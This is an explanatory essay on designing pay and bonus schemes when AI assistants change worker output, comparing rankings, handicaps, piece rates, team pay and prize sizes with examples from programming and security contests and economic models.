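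Ohio State University's *Designing Effective Pay-for-performance Systems for Employees and Suppliers* advises employers to use relative pay only if common luck is large, teamwork is unimportant, individual performance is clear and people have little opportunity for sabotage. Common luck is large on Ana's team, but teamwork is probably important too, because agents rely on one another's solutions. AI assistance also makes individual performance less clear.

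### Separate rankings and handicaps

Ranking people only against each other removes the AI they can't beat and restores the company's promise to pay every bonus. But it doesn't help if some of those people have better tools. Suppose five of the ten agents get an assistant that adds 100 tickets a month. If all ten are ranked together, these five win almost all of the four bonuses. Since four of the five can expect a bonus anyway, they cut their extra effort from 32 tickets to about 21, while the other five almost stop trying.

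Two separate rankings bring everyone back to 32, but smaller groups have drawbacks. Each colleague is a larger obstacle, so a worker gains more by sabotaging one. Collusion is also easier. In Brookins and Jindapon's model, ten people need a 91% chance of another contest to sustain an agreement to hold back, while five need only 83%.

The main weakness is that the company must know who uses AI. An agent in the group without AI who secretly used the assistant would almost certainly win, which would raise the agent's expected bonus by about $1,000 a month. The honest members of that group would then have little reason to try.

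A handicap keeps everyone in one ranking, but the company has to get its size right. The assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied raised output by 15% on average, which would be 60 tickets for an agent who resolves 400. If the company deducted 60 tickets from everyone who used such a tool, it would penalize top agents, who gained almost nothing from it. If it set individual handicaps from past results, agents would have a reason to do badly before the next adjustment. Handicapping an AI rival would also give agents a renewed reason to sabotage it, because all ten would benefit from its mistakes.

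### How contests treat AI entrants

Several contest organizers have separated people from AI rather than handicap it. *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC* (2024), from the Japanese programming contest site AtCoder, reported that AI had no significant overall effect on ratings, but that many users were dissatisfied and enjoyed competing much less. AtCoder tightened its ban on AI in two series of contests and exempted a third, for which it planned to choose only problems that AI couldn't solve. Less than a year later, *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* (2025) extended the restrictions to the third series. An employer that relies on finding tasks too hard for AI may likewise have to keep looking for new ones.

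AtCoder was more permissive in its heuristic contests, where people look for the best solution they can find to a problem too hard to solve perfectly. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the company's AI agent finished 21st among more than 1,000 people in one of them. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) then banned most AI use in the short heuristic contests from August 29, with exceptions for translation and some code completion. AtCoder worried that people's own reasoning mattered less and that those who could pay for expensive AI plans had an advantage.

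For the longer contests, AtCoder's *Survey on Participation Divisions for Long-Term AHCs* (2026) proposed one division for people who don't use AI and another for people who do. Both groups would solve the same problems and appear on the same standings page, with a mark showing each person's division, but AtCoder would calculate their ratings separately. The AI division would exclude systems built specifically to solve these contests. AtCoder is also considering an official AI service with a fixed credit limit, which would give everyone the same access.

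Enforcing a division by AI access is harder. In July, AtCoder said in *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) that ordinary chat services would remain allowed in long contests even if they tested code automatically, because users can't easily tell what those services do internally. It later crossed out that passage and promised an unambiguous rule. A support company that divided its staff by AI access would face a similar problem if ordinary office software gained AI features.

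HackerOne, a platform where people earn rewards for finding security flaws, divided its competitors differently. NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* reports that a tool from the company XBOW became the first non-human to top the platform's US leaderboard, with 285 reported vulnerabilities. According to CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting*, critics objected to comparing a tool managed by a company with the work of individuals. HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* announced that the leaderboard would distinguish individual researchers from "AI-powered collectives". It is easier to check whether an account belongs to a person or a company than whether that person uses AI, but the rule doesn't address any differences in AI use among individuals.

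Other organizers let AI compete without letting it take people's prizes. Meta's Hacker Cup, a programming contest, added an AI track in 2024 (PyTorch, *Announcing Hacker Cup AI Track at NeurIPS 2024*, 2024). In *Meta Hacker Cup 2025* (2025), the organizer SecondThread explained that people competed for cash in their own track that year, while AI systems had the same time limits and unlimited computing power. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a contest for students, planned a separate leaderboard for AI models in August 2026. Under its rules (IOAI, 2026), models would receive each set of tasks when the matching student round began.

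The security contest LakeCTF bans generative AI completely. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* argues that beginners aren't motivated to learn when their peers can use ChatGPT to solve a challenge in one attempt. This is an organizer's opinion, but it matches the discouragement effect.

Contests like these exist largely to test people, so their organizers lose little by banning AI. A support company wants customers to get help, and it would resolve fewer tickets if it banned a useful assistant. AtCoder's proposal for long contests is a better model for an employer, because people could keep using AI while competing only with others who have it.

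### Piece rates and fixed standards

Piece rates and fixed standards give Ana no reason to harm a colleague, and a stronger AI doesn't reduce her pay unless the company changes the terms. But workers disagree about whether a standard is better than a ranking.

In *The implications of rating systems on workforce performance*, Green and Rahmani (2021) use a mathematical model to compare a ranking with a fixed standard. Each worker knows their own ability but not the others', and luck doesn't affect the results. High-ability workers prefer the standard because they know what they have to achieve. Lower-ability workers prefer the ranking because they might beat their colleagues even if they couldn't meet the standard.

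For the employer, a fixed standard can produce better performance when the group is small or when improvement takes workers little effort, as in many routine jobs. A ranking does better in large groups and in jobs where improvement takes more effort. If AI makes routine work easier to improve, then in the model, fixed standards therefore work better for that work. But the model leaves out common shocks, one of the main reasons to rank people.

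The company also has to promise not to raise the standard whenever people do well, or they will put in less effort, which is known as the ratchet effect. If it paid Ana $16 for each ticket above a target but raised the next month's target by half of her extra tickets, her effort would fall from 32 extra tickets to 16.

A promise never to change the target could be expensive, though. If an assistant adds 100 tickets to each agent's count, the company owes the ten agents another $16,000 a month for work the assistant made possible. The company could more realistically promise to adjust the target once for each new tool, by an amount measured in a trial, and never in response to an individual's results. The people in the trial would still have a reason to work slowly, so the company could pay them a flat wage during the trial or run it with another team.

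### Adjusting for difficulty with AI

The company can also use AI to measure how hard Ana's tickets are without including the AI in the ranking. In the example, this reduces the swing in her bonus from $850 to $400. As in the earlier variance example, the comparison removes the common shock and the 60% of the variance in her own luck that comes from ticket difficulty, but the AI's own random variation adds back 10%, so half of the variance in her own luck remains.

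Ana would gain if the AI did badly on her tickets. If she could choose her work, she might pick tickets that are hard for the AI but easy for her, such as those that only require calling a warehouse. Assigning tickets at random would prevent that. The company should also measure difficulty with a separate copy of the AI that doesn't learn from the team's notes, so that withholding a solution can't raise anyone's pay.

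Code4rena, which runs contests to find flaws in blockchain software, used automated tools in a similar way. The first hour of each contest was a race between bots, according to Code4rena's *Historical info*. Code4rena shared the best bot's report with the human contestants within 24 hours, and people earned nothing for reporting the issues it had found. Up to 10% of each prize pool was set aside for the bots, which left slightly less for people, but no bot could outrank them.

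This system directed people's effort towards flaws that the bots missed. But a better bot left people with fewer flaws to earn money from, and anyone who started before the report came out might work for nothing. Code4rena now lists the bot reports as deprecated.

### Team pay

Team pay gives Ana a reason to share what she knows and to want the AI to work well. In the robot experiments, people liked a fast robot only when its points improved their own odds. But team pay also encourages free riding. If the company splits the $16 for each ticket among ten people, Ana receives $1.60 for each one she resolves, so left to herself she would resolve about 3 extra tickets instead of 32.

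*Optimal Incentives for Teams* (Che and Yoo, 2001) shows that when people work together repeatedly, they can give one another reasons to work that the contract doesn't provide. The best scheme may then be a modest group incentive. *Short-lived Teams with Mutual Monitoring* (Yang, 2003) explains that team members can see whether a colleague has worked, even though the employer sees only the team's results, and can punish shirking by shirking later themselves.

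Suppose all ten agents in the support team agree to resolve 32 extra tickets. Each gains $256 a month after the cost of effort, compared with $49 if everyone free rides. An agent who breaks the agreement gains an extra $207 once, then loses $207 in each later month because the others free ride too. The agreement holds if the chance of another month together is at least 50%. Ana and Ben needed nearly the same chance, 47%, to sustain their agreement to hold back under a ranking. Working together repeatedly therefore helps the employer under team pay but hurts it under a ranking.

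Yang points out two problems with Che and Yoo's argument. If the whole team starts shirking, the employer will notice and may dissolve the team, so the threat of collective shirking isn't fully credible. The argument also fails if everyone knows when the team will end. Nobody can be punished later for shirking in the last month, so everyone will shirk then. That means the threat can't deter shirking in the month before either, and so on back to the first month.

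Yang finds that short-lived teams can still succeed if members check on one another during the project and finishing it is worth much more than nearly finishing it. In a two-week project, for example, each person might work in the second week only if both worked in the first. This could apply to agents who handle a complicated refund case together, since an unfinished refund is worth little to the customer.

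AI could weaken both versions. If Ben's assistant writes good replies, Ana may not be able to tell whether he is working. If the company can replace the team with AI, the agents may expect fewer months together. Glover and Kim (2020), in *Optimal Team Composition*, find that workers in complementary roles are better at giving each other incentives than interchangeable workers are. A company might therefore do better to build a team of people with different skills than to put ten people with the same assistant on the same queue.

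In *Collaborating with GenAI*, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2025) model how AI affects a team without this repeated contact. Each worker receives a fixed share of what the team produces. AI makes part of a worker's contribution at no cost, and a manager can replace anyone with AI and keep that person's share.

In one of Taitler and Ben-Porat's examples, two workers each receive 30% of the team's output, which depends on multiplying their contributions. Without AI, one worker makes full effort, the other makes a quarter of full effort, and the output is 4. With AI, the second worker can contribute something without trying, so this worker stops making an effort and output falls to about 3.6. The manager then earns 1.4 by keeping both workers and 2.5 by replacing the second. Taitler and Ben-Porat also prove that an AI that adds almost nothing can sometimes make a worker go from full effort to none.

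Replacing people can also reduce the effort of those who stay, because a person who contributes little directly may still make it worthwhile for the others to work. Taitler and Ben-Porat simulated 10,000 teams of twelve. In about 70% of them, the manager did best by keeping at least ten people. But when the manager repeatedly removed people who seemed to add less than their share, judging by everyone's current effort, about 80% of the teams ended up with no people.

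Those simulations multiply everyone's contributions, so one weak contribution lowers the value of all the others. The output of Ana's team is mostly the sum of separate tickets, and for work like that the model predicts that replacing one person won't change anyone else's effort. The danger is greater for projects where every part has to work.

Some schemes try to keep the benefits of team pay while limiting free riding. *Non-Monitoring Monitoring in Teams* (Park and Song, 2025) proposes a bonus for reporting free riders, payable only if the team succeeds. In their model, the possibility of being reported is enough to make everyone work, so nobody has to monitor. Real coworkers might resent such a bonus.

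Employers can also pay people for their own success and add a bonus when their colleagues succeed too. *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (2024) finds that a contract of this kind best protects an employer against the worst case when the employer doesn't know everything workers could do instead of the intended work. This lack of knowledge is a realistic worry when AI gives workers new shortcuts. But relative pay is better if a common shock makes workers succeed or fail together.

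### How large should the top prize be?

Qiu and colleagues argue that larger rewards at the top encourage skilled work when AI makes routine work easy. Lazear argues that larger gaps between prizes encourage sabotage. Both can be right, so the best gap between prizes depends on the job.

In Ana's team, the greatest danger is that people keep useful methods to themselves. Suppose she finds a way of using AI that would help each colleague resolve ten more tickets. With four bonuses of $1,600, sharing it would cost her about $160 a month in expected winnings, and raising the bonuses to $3,200 would increase that loss to about $320. A company whose staff depend on one another's knowledge should therefore worry more about sabotage and keep the prizes small.

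Larger prizes are safer when people work on separate tasks and an outsider judges the results. The tomato packers marked down the quality of one another's work when their ratings helped decide a large prize. Larger prizes are more useful when good results depend on ideas that AI can't easily supply. The company could, for example, offer a large prize for the best new way of handling refunds and pay for everyday tickets by the piece.

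For a prize of this kind, the company might limit the number of contestants. *When Everyone Can Submit* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this option after participation rose sharply on platforms such as Kaggle and Freelancer, a marketplace where clients can also run contests. AI makes entries easier to produce, but organizers still have to evaluate them all.

In the model, an organizer ranks everyone who registers by ability and admits only the best. It announces the ability of the strongest person it rejected, so the finalists know that all their rivals are better than that. They then compete for a single prize. When many people register, the average best performance approaches this share of a fixed maximum, where m is the number of finalists:

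m ÷ (2m − 1)

The best performance makes up 67% of total performance with two finalists, 56% with five, and close to 50% when everyone competes. Choosing two finalists instead of letting everyone compete improves the best performance by about a third. Total performance stays the same, because the finalists' extra effort exactly replaces the effort lost by turning the others away.

A shortlist of two would suit a company that needs one excellent refund procedure, but not a company that wants ten people to resolve more tickets. The company must also be able to judge ability in advance. In simulations, a shortlist of two still beat an open contest when those judgments contained substantial errors, but the errors were random. If past results mostly reflect who had the best AI tool, the company could repeatedly choose the wrong people.

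Liu and colleagues also find that a single prize is best, but in the tournament example ten people worked harder for four bonuses than for one. The single-prize finding assumes that each extra unit of effort is equally hard however much a person has already done, and that luck doesn't affect the outcome. Ana gets tired and luck affects her ticket count, so the finding shouldn't guide her monthly bonus. With only two finalists, each also gains as much from harming the rival as from improving their own work, so they should work separately.

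*Optimal Large-Contest Design* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2026) finds that when performance is easy to measure accurately, a large contest produces the most total effort if prizes are awarded at random among everyone who passes a threshold. The lottery increases effort by attracting people who would otherwise not compete. When luck affects results more, giving prizes to the best performers is better. The British Academy, a UK research funder, uses a lottery for some grant proposals that meet its quality standard. A lottery would probably not suit Ana's team, because luck in one month can change her count by more than all her extra effort does.

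### Paying the people who train the AI

If an AI learns from Ana's replies and helps her colleagues overtake her, paying by rank penalizes her for being useful. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked whether employers should pay workers for the data they provide, since top agents supply the best examples but gain least from the tool. Limiting what the AI can do can protect a top agent's lead, but paying that agent for the data would let everyone keep the better tool.

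In the ranking of ten people, Ana loses about $1.78 whenever a colleague resolves one more ticket. If the company paid her that amount for each ticket her methods added to a colleague's count, she would no longer lose by sharing them. The payment is a ninth of the $16 a ticket is worth to the company in the earlier examples. It wouldn't restore the effort she used to put into staying ahead, but it would give her a reason to develop methods that others can use.

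The company would have to work out how much of the improvement came from Ana's replies, which is difficult when an AI learns from thousands of conversations. A flat payment for each reply would be simpler, but it would reward people for writing many similar ones. The company could instead test the AI with and without one group's replies and divide the payment among the group, though that would bring back free riding. The company would also have to commit to paying Ana after the AI had learned her method, when it no longer needed her cooperation.

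The stock-image companies Shutterstock and Adobe have paid contributors whose pictures helped train image generators. Those contributors are outside suppliers, so their experience is weak evidence of whether such payments would encourage Ana to share her methods with colleagues who compete with her for a bonus.
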